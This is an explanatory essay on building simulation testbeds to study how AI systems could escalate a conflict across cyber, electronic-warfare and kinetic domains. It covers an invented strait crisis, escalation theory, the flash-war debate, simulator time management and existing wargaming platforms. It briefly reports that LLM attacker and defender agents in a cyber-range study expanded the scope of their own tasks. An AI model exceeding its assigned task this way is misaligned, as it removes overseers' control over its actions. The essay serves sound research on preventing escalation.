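# Red-team and blue-team testbeds for studying escalation between AI systems in cyber, electronic and kinetic conflict

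## How automated systems could escalate a conflict across domains

An escalation testbed is a simulated conflict that researchers run repeatedly under controlled conditions to find out what makes it escalate. Escalation here means a rise in intensity or scope that at least one side regards as crossing a significant threshold. Opposing teams act against each other through computer networks, the radio spectrum and physical force, with AI systems as some or all of the players. Testbeds draw on military wargaming, Cold War writing about how limited wars become unlimited, and newer work on machines that act without waiting for a person. No public study found so far combines all three domains with AI on both sides, so each piece of evidence covers only part of the problem.

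### An invented crisis

Two neighbouring states, Blue and Red, dispute a strait. Their forces are on alert, and neither government wants a war.

At 02:10 a Red warship escorting a convoy switches on a jammer, as it has on two earlier nights, and a Blue coastal radar loses coverage of forty kilometres of sea. The jamming damages nothing, and coverage will return when it stops. Red's captain considers it routine.

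At 02:11 Blue's automated network defence, which also receives the status of the radars, registers both the loss of the radar picture and unfamiliar traffic on a port's logistics network. The traffic comes from a Red spy service that has been copying shipping records for months. The system's designers set it to treat a loss of radar together with a network intrusion as preparation for a strike, so it raises the alert level by one step and disables the server in Red that sent the traffic.

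At 02:12 a patrol of Blue drones receives the new alert level. Following their standing orders for that level, the drones cut their distance from the convoy from sixty kilometres to twenty and turn on their targeting radars.

Red's navy put the warship's air defence into automatic mode when the server went offline. At 02:13 the system detects several aircraft approaching with their targeting radars on and shoots down two of them.

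At 02:14, a Blue duty officer has about three minutes to decide on a recommendation to strike the convoy. The screen lists a blind radar, a network intrusion and two lost aircraft, all of which support the recommendation.

Nobody in this story disobeys an order, and each rule looks sensible on its own. The conflict escalates because of the links between domains. In this field, a domain is a way of acting on an opponent: cyber (through computer networks), electronic warfare (through the radio spectrum, for example by jamming) or kinetic (through physical force). The word has a wider military use. *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (Manzo, 2011) follows US doctrine and counts land, air, sea, space and cyberspace as domains. Manzo also points out that an attack can cross domains through its consequences even when the weapon and target are in the same domain, since disabling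 a computer network or a sensor matters mostly for its effect on the ships and aircraft that rely on it. Cross-domain coupling is the degree to which an act in one domain produces a reply in another, and in the strait it is high at every step.

To turn the story into an experiment, researchers divide it among three teams. The red team plays the adversary and the blue team plays one's own side. A control team, which wargamers often call the white cell, runs the scenario, passes each side only the information it would really have, and decides what happens as a result of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. The control team can use a physics model to determine whether the jammer blinds the radar at that range, and a fixed table of odds to determine whether the air defence hits two drones or none. But it has to rely on human judges or a language model to decide whether Blue's cabinet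 would treat two lost drones as an act of war. A testbed runs through the night several hundred times, rather than once as in a single exercise, with changes such as the jammer starting ten minutes later, the spies being absent, or a person controlling the link between the alert level and the drones.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The definition of escalation given above follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph that RAND, a US research organisation, wrote for the US Air Force. The phrase "at least one side" is the key part of the definition because, in this account, thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, and one side may not recognise a threshold that is clear to the other. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian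 Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

That was inadvertent escalation, an intentional act that one side did not expect the other to see as crossing a threshold. Deliberate escalation is more familiar: a side intensifies the conflict on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. Accidental escalation comes from error, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a border. Deterrence works on deliberate escalation, clearer statements about thresholds work on inadvertent escalation, and training and good rules of engagement reduce accidents.

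Red's jamming was inadvertent escalation. It would have been deliberate if the captain had meant it as a warning, or accidental if a technician had thrown the wrong switch. Blue's radar log would look the same in all three cases, so a testbed has to record what each player expected as well as what it did. This is harder for automated systems such as the drone patrol, which had no expectations to record. To classify its move, researchers have to ask the officers who wrote the standing orders how they thought Red would interpret a patrol at twenty kilometres, and quite possibly the officers never considered it.

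### Kahn's ladder and why it fits badly

Much discussion of escalation still uses the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, according to a summary in Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), and runs from a disagreement between states to nuclear catastrophe. Kahn did not think that states had to climb it in order. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reprints, he called it a convenient list of options and wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, none of them "necessarily or inexorably to be followed".

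Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, calls the escalation ladder "increasingly unhelpful" because the orderly, nearly predictable climb it suggests has become ingrained in strategists' thinking. She proposes the "wormhole" instead, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarises on its website as an opening through which rivals could pass suddenly and unintentionally from low-level hostility to strategic conflict.

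An escalation ladder is useful to two opponents only if they roughly agree which rung they are on. Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was uniquely easy to define and understand. Cyber and electronic acts have no line as clear. The victim may not notice some of them for weeks, and an act that nobody notices cannot work as a signal. Many are reversible, like the jamming in the strait, and it is unclear how to classify a reversible act. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists as an open problem which non-kinetic operations would count as a "use of force" or "armed attack" under international law. Small incidents that each fall short of these thresholds might also add up over time to something that a government treats as force.

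Attribution is also difficult, and not only for cyber operations. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones in a covert operation, "Spider Web", against airfields across Russia, and disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. Wan notes that Russia knew who had attacked it but still had to ask whether Western states had helped and whether Ukraine had meant to damage its nuclear forces. Spying on a network also looks much like preparing to attack it because, as Manzo observes, the two use similar technology and differ mainly in effect. The software in the strait confused the two in the case of the shipping records.

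Manzo describes a case similar to the invented one. During a crisis, before any shooting, China jams or dazzles US satellites, and the United States replies with a cyber attack that scrambles China's satellite-tracking data. The reply is proportionate if the test is whether it stays below physical destruction and hits only the systems already involved, but it is an escalation if the test is whether it opens a new domain. Manzo argues that both sides should judge such acts by their real-world effects, not their domain. That is sensible up to a point, but effects take time to appear. At 02:11 Blue's software had almost no effects to measure, and it acted on a forecast. Fifteen years after Manzo called for a shared framework, Wan still finds no common baseline, and adds that ministries within one government may disagree about how escalatory a given act is.

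Cyber operations can calm a conflict as well as escalate it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) found that states had never answered another state's cyber attack with conventional force. In relatively calm periods, such operations relieve pressure because leaders see them as temporary, covert and unlikely to kill. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down a US drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have caused about 150 casualties and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers instead. The article argues that the effect could reverse in an acute crisis. Cyber capabilities work best as a surprise, so a state that already expects war has a reason to use them early. This part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning, because the decades of incidents that support the calming effect included few sufficiently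 severe crises. In a testbed, the same cyber act may therefore calm one scenario and escalate another, depending on how tense the opening situation is.

### The flash-war hypothesis

The escalation described so far could happen even if humans made every decision. The flash-war hypothesis adds that automated systems could respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has argued for taking this hypothesis seriously since at least 2018. His article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) compares the risk to stock market crashes that trading algorithms have set off within minutes. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading, but battlefields have no equivalent.

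In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre argued that each side has a reason to remove slow human approvals because faster reactions win engagements. Even a side that would rather keep them comes under pressure, because a rival with fast but poor automated decisions may still win. He added that each military can test its own systems, but not against the enemy's, which it has never seen, so the two sides' systems first interact for real during a crisis. A testbed is meant to study that interaction beforehand, but its hardest problem is that its builders have not seen the enemy's systems either.

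Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also argue from Cold War experience and the use of remotely controlled weapons that autonomous weapons will feed an arms race and make crises less stable. A RAND commentary (2020) makes the same prediction about a confrontation between the United States and Russia. Even a US commission that wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 conceded, in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, that unchecked global use of such weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation". These sources are respectable, but their arguments rest largely on analogy and history.

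In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the sceptics Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias object that nobody had properly tested the claims about flash wars, and that the literature neglects an old finding that better information tends to calm crises. They also doubt that a senior leader would hand every decision to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which sets out both sides, adds that militaries want weapons that work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give a leader more time to think, as Scharre accepts. A 2024 article from CNAS, Scharre's own institute, adds that wars rarely begin without a leader's authorisation. That is true, but in no past crisis had both sides given machines this much to do, and a crisis can escalate a long way inadvertently before a leader authorises war.

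In 2023, Jensen and colleagues ran a test in which 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, played the part of one nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated from pressure to limited strikes to theatre-wide conventional attack. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other group did not know those capabilities. The groups did not differ significantly in how aggressively they responded in the first round, but they did in the last. By then, players with the estimate chose limited strikes, while those without it chose a stronger conventional response, partly to compensate for the missing information.

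CSIS reads the opening result as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but finding no difference between two groups drawn from only 29 people is weak evidence. A bigger problem is that the game contained no AI. It tested how experienced people act on their beliefs about a rival's machines at the pace of a seminar, whereas a flash war by definition moves too fast for such people to affect it. The late result is more interesting for testbeds because it suggests that ignorance of the other side's systems can also lead humans to escalate.

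The players also argued that a model trained on past crises should treat a burst of enemy activity as ordinary and seldom predict an attack, because wars are rare. This argument deserves a direct test. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers of a warning system would have to train it on simulated ones. How readily the system predicts an attack would then depend on how common the designers made war in the simulated data.

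Much of the disagreement shrinks once warning is separated from response. The sceptics are mostly describing automation that detects and sorts information, which can give people more time to decide, while Scharre is mostly describing automation that acts on the result, which takes that time away. Blue's software did both within a minute. If it had stopped after sorting the information and reported that the radar was dark, that the port traffic looked like months-old spying and that the two might be unrelated, the officer on duty would have had the rest of the night to decide what to do. How much of each kind of automation a military fields is an empirical question.

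### Where machines already act

The clearest case comes from kinetic conflict, where navies and armies have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once people switch this mode on, the system engages incoming threats by itself. Scharre notes in an interview that these defences have seen little wartime use in automatic mode, and that the US Patriot system was involved in shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. He also described attack drones in Ukraine as mostly under remote control, which makes them less independent than their reputation suggests. Wan reports that AI played a part in training the Spider Web drones, a much smaller role than deciding to launch the raid. According to The News (2026), reporting on the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, AI in nuclear command is currently believed to do support work such as maintenance and monitoring.

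In the cyber and electronic domains, it is less clear from public information what automated systems may do without human approval. Network-defence software routinely blocks connections and isolates machines on its own, and military aircraft carry protective equipment that can respond automatically to a hostile radar. Both defend the network or aircraft they are installed on. The invented crisis assumes that Blue's software has a much broader permission, to disable a server in another country. A testbed should treat that assumption as a setting to vary.

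Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, expects people to keep the final say over nuclear force and sees the danger in decision-support systems, which shape what those people see. The paper's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that checking one of its targets could take as little as 20 seconds, though their accounts remain largely unverified. If they are right, some of those checks were much shorter than the three minutes available to the duty officer at 02:14, whose screen shows only agreement.

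### Three kinds of AI player

In a testbed, programs stand in for all these systems, and sometimes for the officer as well. A scripted agent follows rules written in advance, like the standing orders that moved the drones. An agent trained by reinforcement learning plays the simulated conflict many thousands of times and learns to favour the moves that scored highest. A prompted language model is given a written account of the situation and produces a move in words, often with reasons.

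## Choosing a question and linking the simulators

The choice among these players, like almost everything else about a testbed's design, depends on the question its builders want to answer. Testbeds suit three questions well: how one AI system behaves under stress, which of two rules of engagement leads to less escalation, and whether there are paths to escalation that nobody has thought of. A design that suits one question is usually wasteful or misleading for the others.

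### What each question needs

Suppose Blue's navy wants to know whether its network defence software would misclassify routine night-time activity in the strait. The researchers need the real software, or a copy that makes the same decisions, because results from a different system would not apply to it. Red can be a script that jams, spies and escorts convoys on a timetable, since a more sophisticated Red would make the software's inputs harder to control. Fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches the physical world, matters mostly for those inputs, including how often radar status reports arrive, how many are false and how long the gaps last. The simulation doesn't need to model the warship's engines. Each run costs little because it involves no people or language models, so the researchers can do thousands and change one input at a time.

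Suppose the navy has to choose between a rule that lets drones approach to twenty kilometres and one that stops them at forty. The effect of either rule depends on how Red responds, so both sides need players that can react, and the researchers should use the same players and random draws under both rules. The simulation has to be realistic in the parts the rule affects, such as radar ranges and aircraft speeds for a rule about distance, or decision times for a rule about human approval. Smaller differences between the rules take more runs to detect. By the usual statistical conventions, it takes about 300 runs of each rule to tell a 30% escalation rate from a 20% one, but about 60 to tell 30% from 10%.

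A search for unknown escalation paths needs players that can surprise the designers, so scripted players won't work. It also needs several different players, because a search with a single language model will mostly find paths that reflect that model's tendencies. Physical detail matters less, because the results are leads to be checked later in a better simulation. The search also needs many runs. If a path appears on average once in a thousand runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

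Wargames between people can help identify a question, but they cannot supply numbers like these to answer it. Drawing on earlier work, *A Computer-Assisted Multi-Domain Operations Wargaming Concept* (Muurmans, Bezemer and Toubman, 2025) explains that wargames involve creative decisions and few repetitions, so they rarely give reproducible results, whereas a simulation with automated decision-makers may.

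### A true record and two partly false pictures

Every testbed needs a record of what is really happening, hidden from both sides. For the strait, it would hold the position of each drone, whether the jammer is on, and what the spies have copied. Muurmans and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre keep this record in one central database that supplies data to every simulator and stores the results.

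The alternative is to leave the record spread across the simulators, as in the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard that the US Department of Defense developed in the mid-1990s for joining separately built simulators. *Distributed Simulation Systems* (Fujimoto, 2003) sets out its rules. The simulators, called federates, form a federation and exchange all data through a shared program, the runtime infrastructure, which stores none of the simulated objects. Only one federate at a time may update a given property of an object, such as a drone's position. Without a rule like this, the aircraft simulator could keep updating a drone's position after the air-defence simulator had recorded the drone as shot down.

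The testbed needs a filter between the record and each player. In the Dutch prototype, enemy units appear on the map only after a reconnaissance action, and jammed units may appear inaccurately. The inaccuracy matters more than the gaps, because a commander who knows that a radar is not working can be careful, while one whose screen shows a ship ten kilometres from its true position has no reason to be. The testbed should save what each side sees alongside the true record at every moment. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether a player escalated because its information was bad or because it misjudged good information.

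Training simulators often filter information at the receiving end, which would be dangerous here. Many of them use Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), a standard that grew out of a US military project of the 1980s. Under DIS, the sender broadcasts accurate "ground truth" and the receiving simulator degrades it to allow for smoke or the limits of a sensor, according to Fujimoto and Weatherly in *HLA Time Management and DIS*. That is fine for a tank crew looking at a screen, but an AI player connected directly to the network would get the truth before it was degraded. A learning agent could then come to depend on information that no real commander has. The control team should therefore run the filter and send the players only its output.

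There is no settled method for designing the filter. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war, even for the blue side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood thinks AI personas of commanders and operators may help. Such personas might capture how people misread a situation, but they would not determine what those people's sensors should show them.

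### Turning a cyber or electronic effect into lost information

A simulator of ships and aircraft usually has no model of a computer network, so the testbed needs connectors. A connector translates the outcome of a cyber or electronic act into lost, late or corrupted information for a kinetic unit. It does not need to model how the act worked.

In the strait, the radio simulator calculates how much the jammer shortens the coastal radar's range. The connector passes on which radar and sector are affected, how much range is lost and from what moment. The aircraft simulator then lowers the radar's chance of detecting anything in that sector, and the filter removes undetected ships from Blue's map. At the port, copying records breaks nothing, so the spying only adds an alarm to Blue's picture and the ships sail on as before. When Blue disables the server, Red's connector should report the outage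 but not who caused it. That information belongs in the true record, and Red has to work out who was responsible.

Standards exist for some of this. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), which maintains HLA and DIS, has a common format for cyber events called the Cyber Data Exchange Model. In November, Rowe (2024) announced a version for HLA that carries cyber conditions in both directions between kinetic simulations and cyber ranges (closed copies of computer networks used for practice and testing). Electronic warfare was further behind. In April of that year, *Publication of Cyber DEM BONES and EW DEM Study Group Final Report* (Rowe, 2024) announced only a study group's report on an equivalent format.

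An escalation testbed needs links that run both ways, so that a cyber attack can disrupt a mission and the loss of two drones can change what the network defence does next. Most work on linking simulators has served training, where the first direction is enough. *Integrating existing Cyber Ranges and Cyber Tools into LVC Simulations* (Dingemanse, Drop and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of such links as raising awareness among general military personnel of what a cyberattack could do to a mission. *CyberSTRIKE*, a US Office of Naval Research framework still in development, sends simulated cyber and electronic effects to shipboard systems during exercises.

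### Milliseconds, minutes and weeks

Jamming takes effect in milliseconds, aircraft take minutes to reach their destinations, and a network intrusion can take weeks. Simulating a three-week intrusion in one-millisecond steps would require about 1.8 billion steps, and almost nothing would happen in nearly all of them.

Designers have a few ways round this, each with a drawback. They can start the run on the night of the crisis and treat the spies' progress as a starting condition, but then the spies cannot change their plans as tension rises over the preceding weeks. They can average the jammer's changing effect over each second, but this hides a half-second gap that an automatic system might have reacted to. Or they can let the simulators jump from one event to the next, or run at different rates, which keeps the detail but makes coordination harder. *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts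 and Time Constraint Equations* (Dexter and Crues, 2025) addresses the problem of different rates in NASA's space simulations and calls time management "probably one of the least understood and least used" of HLA's services.

The time players take to compute their decisions can also distort the simulation. The US Air Force wanted simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026). At that speed, if a language model takes ten seconds to answer, about 28 hours of the crisis go by. The simulated clock therefore has to stop during the calculation. The testbed should then advance the clock by a decision time set in the scenario, perhaps 200 milliseconds for the network defence and three minutes for the duty officer. If it counts the real delay instead, slow responses from a busy data centre will look like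 hesitation by Blue.

### How linked simulators keep events in order

Under DIS, each simulator runs on its own hardware clock and typically handles messages in the order they arrive, and some messages never arrive. Fujimoto and Weatherly explain that this was tolerable because people usually cannot detect timing errors of up to 100 milliseconds. An automatic defence can act several times in that interval, so this reasoning does not carry over to a testbed full of software.

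HLA offers stricter time management as an option. Every message carries a timestamp in simulated time, and the infrastructure holds the message until no earlier one can still arrive. A simulator must request permission to advance its clock and wait until the infrastructure grants it.

The infrastructure uses a guarantee called lookahead to decide when a simulator can safely advance its clock. A simulator at time *T* with a lookahead of *L* will not send any message with a timestamp earlier than *T* + *L*. The safe limit for any simulator is the smallest *T* + *L* among all the others, or the timestamp of a message still in transit if that is smaller. The shortest lookahead therefore limits how fast the whole federation can advance. For example, suppose every simulator is at exactly 02:10, the network simulator has a lookahead of five seconds, and the radio simulator has a lookahead of one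 millisecond. The aircraft simulator can safely handle events only up to one millisecond past 02:10, after which it has to wait and request another advance.

Lookahead has to be based on a real property of the system being simulated. Fujimoto and Weatherly give the example of a tank that takes at least 500 milliseconds to respond to its operator, which lets its simulator use a lookahead of 500 milliseconds. Jamming allows almost no lookahead, because a radio signal crosses forty kilometres in about 0.13 milliseconds. Fujimoto warns in *Zero Lookahead and Repeatability in the High Level Architecture* that setting the lookahead to zero has important consequences for whether a run can be repeated exactly. It is usually better to use a real delay, such as the time the radar takes to report that it has lost its picture.

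A short lookahead also slows the simulation. In Fujimoto's example, two simulators have reached time 100, each with a lookahead of 1, and the next real event is at 200. Under the oldest method, they send a hundred empty messages to get there. Newer methods share the time of the next event so that all the simulators can jump straight to it. This helps a lot when simulating an intrusion that is quiet for days.

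Another family of methods lets each simulator run ahead without waiting for messages from the others. If a message then arrives from an earlier simulation time, the simulator returns to a saved state, cancels what it has sent since then and reruns from there. This can be efficient when only programs are involved, but human players cannot forget a cancelled report they have already seen, so simulators in a testbed with people should wait for messages instead.

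Simulators can handle messages as they arrive or wait to handle them in timestamp order. According to Fujimoto's *Time Management in the High Level Architecture*, handling messages on arrival is faster, but only timestamp order gives every simulator the same sequence of events and makes runs repeatable, so that the same inputs give the same results. Each player's own calculations must also be repeatable. A language model that samples its answers doesn't meet this requirement unless the researchers save the answers and play them back.

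DIS and HLA are both still in use, and SISO lists both as active, although Fujimoto wrote in 2003 that HLA had replaced DIS. A 2025 edition of HLA has superseded IEEE (2010). An HLA federation does not necessarily keep its events in order, because the timing services are optional. The NATO M&S CoE's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) describes a working federation for chemical and nuclear hazards whose connector can share units between simulators "even without a time management process". That is reasonable for the federation's purpose of giving a commander a common map, but it would be a serious flaw in an escalation experiment.

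### Escalation that exists only in the software

Fujimoto and Weatherly give an example of what goes wrong when messages between simulators arrive out of order. Tank A has orders to fire on the first target that comes within range. Tank B comes within range before tank C, but C's message reaches A first, so A fires on the wrong tank. Guaranteeing that messages about causes arrive before messages about their effects would not prevent this, because neither B's movement nor C's caused the other. The simulators need timestamps to put the two movements in the right order.

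The same fault could start a war in the strait. In one version of the night, Red's jammer stops at 02:10:40 and the alarm from the port comes five seconds later. Blue's software raises the alert only if it detects a dark radar and an intrusion together, and in the true record the radar is working again by the time of the alarm. But the radio simulator has a lot to calculate, so its message that the radar is back arrives after the alarm. Blue's software registers both problems at once and disables the server in Red, which sets off a crisis that would not have happened on a faster computer.

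Coarse time steps can also produce a false escalation. At 300 kilometres an hour, the Blue drones would need eight minutes to close from sixty kilometres to twenty. A simulator with one-minute turns that completes every order within the turn moves them that distance in one minute, a speed of 2,400 kilometres an hour. If Red's air defence treats anything that fast as a missile, it fires, and the researchers record an escalation caused by the turn length.

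Messages with identical timestamps can cause a subtler version of this problem. HLA puts them in the same order for every simulator, which helps repeatability. But if the rule always puts Blue's message ahead of Red's, Blue acts first in every simultaneous exchange, and over several hundred runs this looks like a finding about Blue. The testbed should order tied messages at random and save the random draw so that the run can be repeated.

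These faults are fairly easy to test for. Researchers can repeat a set of runs with the same random draws on a slower machine, then with time steps half as long, then with ties broken in the opposite order. None of these changes alters anything in the strait, so if the escalation rate changes, at least part of it comes from the link between the simulators.

A testbed can still include delay and confusion, because real headquarters get reports late and out of order. But the delays have to be part of the scenario, in simulated time, so that researchers can set, vary and repeat them.

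### What existing platforms cover

Each public platform has some of these parts. The platforms are mostly meant for planning, training or security testing, and much of what the press has reported about them is still only planned.

The US Air Force first used WarMatrix, its new wargaming system, in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part and completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours. Physics-based models informed the adjudication, and people remained central to it. Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix* say that the system cut the time to develop a wargame or war plan by 70% to 80%. A wargame used to take 12 to 18 months. The system's outcomes come from AFSIM,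 a government-owned combat simulator that the US military commonly uses to model weapons platforms.

GE 26 showed that WarMatrix can support a large, physics-based wargame with human players, but the system is still some way from an escalation testbed. Two weeks of play produced only one run. Each move covers more than 23 hours, so the whole crisis in the strait, which takes less than five minutes, would fit within a single move. The roadmap in the slides lists the electromagnetic spectrum and a "User vs AI" mode as future work and does not mention cyber.

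The more ambitious plans are further off. In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies about AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against each other or against people. In April officials added to the notice for that request, the U.S. Air Force's *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design (WarMatrix Ecosystem)* (2026), that they did not then intend to ask for proposals. Niewood's remarks in November, which Losey reports, confirm only that the service intends to use AI for both red and blue. The Marine Corps may have results sooner. Its "Mindgame" tournament sets people against an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to Harper (2026) in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April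 2027.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has gone further in connecting AI players to physics simulation. By March 2025, it had connected a language model to AFSIM in a loop, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025). The scenario had two blue players and one red, each of which could be a person or a language model. The team could get a new scenario running in less than two weeks, whereas NextGen Defense reports that setting up an AFSIM scenario can take months. In the resulting tool, GenWar Sim, a player types an order in ordinary English, the software translates it into AFSIM commands, and AFSIM computes the result. A companion tool, GenWar TTX, supplies AI advisers and enemy leaders for discussion-based exercises.

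Staff at Johns Hopkins APL say that players could rewind a game by a turn and try a different move, with both attempts logged. This would be very useful for comparing two rules of engagement, because researchers could test both from the same moment. APL still aims to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days," as a project leader put it, but has not yet done so. AFSIM covers conflict across several domains, but APL has published no example of an AI-against-AI game in which a cyber act leads to a kinetic reply.

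ARL Battlespace, from the US Army Research Laboratory, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is an open-source game in which teams of people and AI agents fight each other, and its designers deliberately left out most of the physical world. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, argue that local terrain would lead an AI to learn minor tactics rather than cooperation and deception. They also criticise AFSIM and similar tools as ageing, hard to learn and poorly suited to developing AI. They ran a pilot experiment in which people played the game, and trained a simple agent on those games. Their example scenarios include cyber deception. Su (2022), in *ARL Battlespace*, lists the ability to extend the game across land, air, sea, space and cyber as a requirement that the platform meets. Meeting that requirement doesn't mean the game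 already covers all five domains, and Su concentrates on examples of crossing obstacles on the ground.

As designed, the Dutch concept is the closest to what an escalation testbed needs. A language model reads the player's order and passes it to whichever existing combat, space, cyber or social media simulator can work out the effect. Muurmans and colleagues say that the language model only routes data and does logical tasks, that the simulators determine what happens, and that the software checks the format of the model's output. Their working prototype has one human decision-maker, and they call the first experiments positive but give no numbers.

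This design has a problem for studying escalation, however, because the same language model also writes red's plan, updates the world and scores the results. If the model is biased toward interpreting actions as hostile, red will act aggressively, the world will change to match, and the scores will reflect the same bias. Researchers who want to measure escalation should use separate models for these jobs, or at least change which model does which job and check whether the results change.

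The best measurements of AI acting against AI come from cyber ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers based on language models in networks with no active defence, then repeated the scenarios with AI defenders working at the same time. Attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their objectives without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. In one military-style scenario, they took over all 16 machines when there were no defenders and none when there were. The design is a good model for a testbed because only the presence of the other side's AI changes between conditions.

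The results also depended on the scenario. A smaller model did as well as a leading one at defending some networks, but in a business network it detected the attacker ten times faster and still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. One of its mistakes was to lock itself out. The researchers also saw agents expand the scope of their own task, which is worrying because spying and attack are already hard to tell apart in cyber conflict. But these experiments covered only the cyber domain, and the defenders could protect their own network but not strike back, so the conflict could not escalate.

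### Physical detail or more runs

With a fixed budget, a more detailed simulation allows fewer runs. Text-only games such as Snow Globe, in which language models play and referee with no physics, are at the cheap end, and full military modelling studies are at the expensive end. Kevin Mather, who leads the GenWar work, places GenWar in between. In Defense News' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), he says it is "not nearly as in depth" as a traditional study but offers "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up learning.

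More runs reduce random error but don't correct mistakes in the model. If the jammer in the strait reaches 25 kilometres and the simulator has it reaching 40, a million runs will give a very precise answer based on the wrong range. Detail is worth adding where a small physical difference changes somebody's decision: whether the radar goes dark, how far away the air defence opens fire, or how many minutes the duty officer has. Elsewhere, a table of odds is probably good enough.

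Speeding up the physics will also add fewer runs than one might hope. A run with forty language-model decisions, made one after another at fifteen seconds each, takes ten minutes even if the combat simulator finishes instantly. A thousand such runs take a week on one machine. Several machines can share the work, but the language models may well then cost more to run than the physics.

The sensible compromise is to use two simulations. Researchers search widely with a simple, fast one, then replay the runs that escalated in a detailed one to see whether the escalation still occurs. This catches false alarms but misses any path to escalation that the simple simulation cannot represent, such as one that depends on a half-second gap in radar coverage that it averages away. Part of the budget for detailed runs should therefore go to cases picked at random, including those in which nothing seemed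 to happen.

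## Modelling the feedback loop and measuring escalation

Linked simulators produce a long record of each side's actions and responses. To tell whether an exchange in that record was growing or dying out, researchers need a model of the feedback between the two sides. They usually start with a pair of equations from the First World War.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who also did major work in meteorology, began developing the equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the war. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives their standard form, in which *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of two hostile countries:

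d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country adds arms in proportion to what the other country has (*ky*) and cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own arms (*ax*). It also has a standing grievance (*g*), which doesn't depend on either country's arms. The second country follows the same rule with its own constants.

If grievances are ignored and the second country holds its arms steady at *y*, the first country stops changing its arms when *ax* = *ky*, at a level of *k*/*a* times *y*. So *k*/*a* is the first country's loop gain, the size of its reply divided by the size of the act it answers, and *l*/*b* is the second country's. The arms race settles down if the product of the two gains is less than 1, or equivalently if *ab* is greater than *kl*. One side can therefore overreact without causing a runaway arms race. For example, gains of 1.2 and 0.7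 have a product of 0.84.

The equations have a poor record of describing real arms races. Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for them, but Smith points out that spending would have grown in the same way if each country had been arming for domestic reasons or against a third country. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this type. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

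Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That assumption is a serious limitation in a theory of governments, but it describes a drone patrol following standing orders fairly well.

### An exchange in three domains

Arms levels change over years, whereas a testbed records separate acts that may be seconds apart. The simplest adaptation describes each act by three numbers, for its cyber, electronic and kinetic intensity, and treats each side's reply as a matrix *M* times the act it answers. The three diagonal entries of *M* give the reply in the same domain as the act, and the six off-diagonal entries give the reply in other domains, which is the cross-domain coupling.

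The exchange grows if the largest eigenvalue of *M* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Because *M* has no negative entries, some mix of cyber, electronic and kinetic activity produces a reply in the same proportions, with its size multiplied by that eigenvalue. Other mixes drift towards this one as the replies go back and forth, so they eventually grow or shrink by the same factor.

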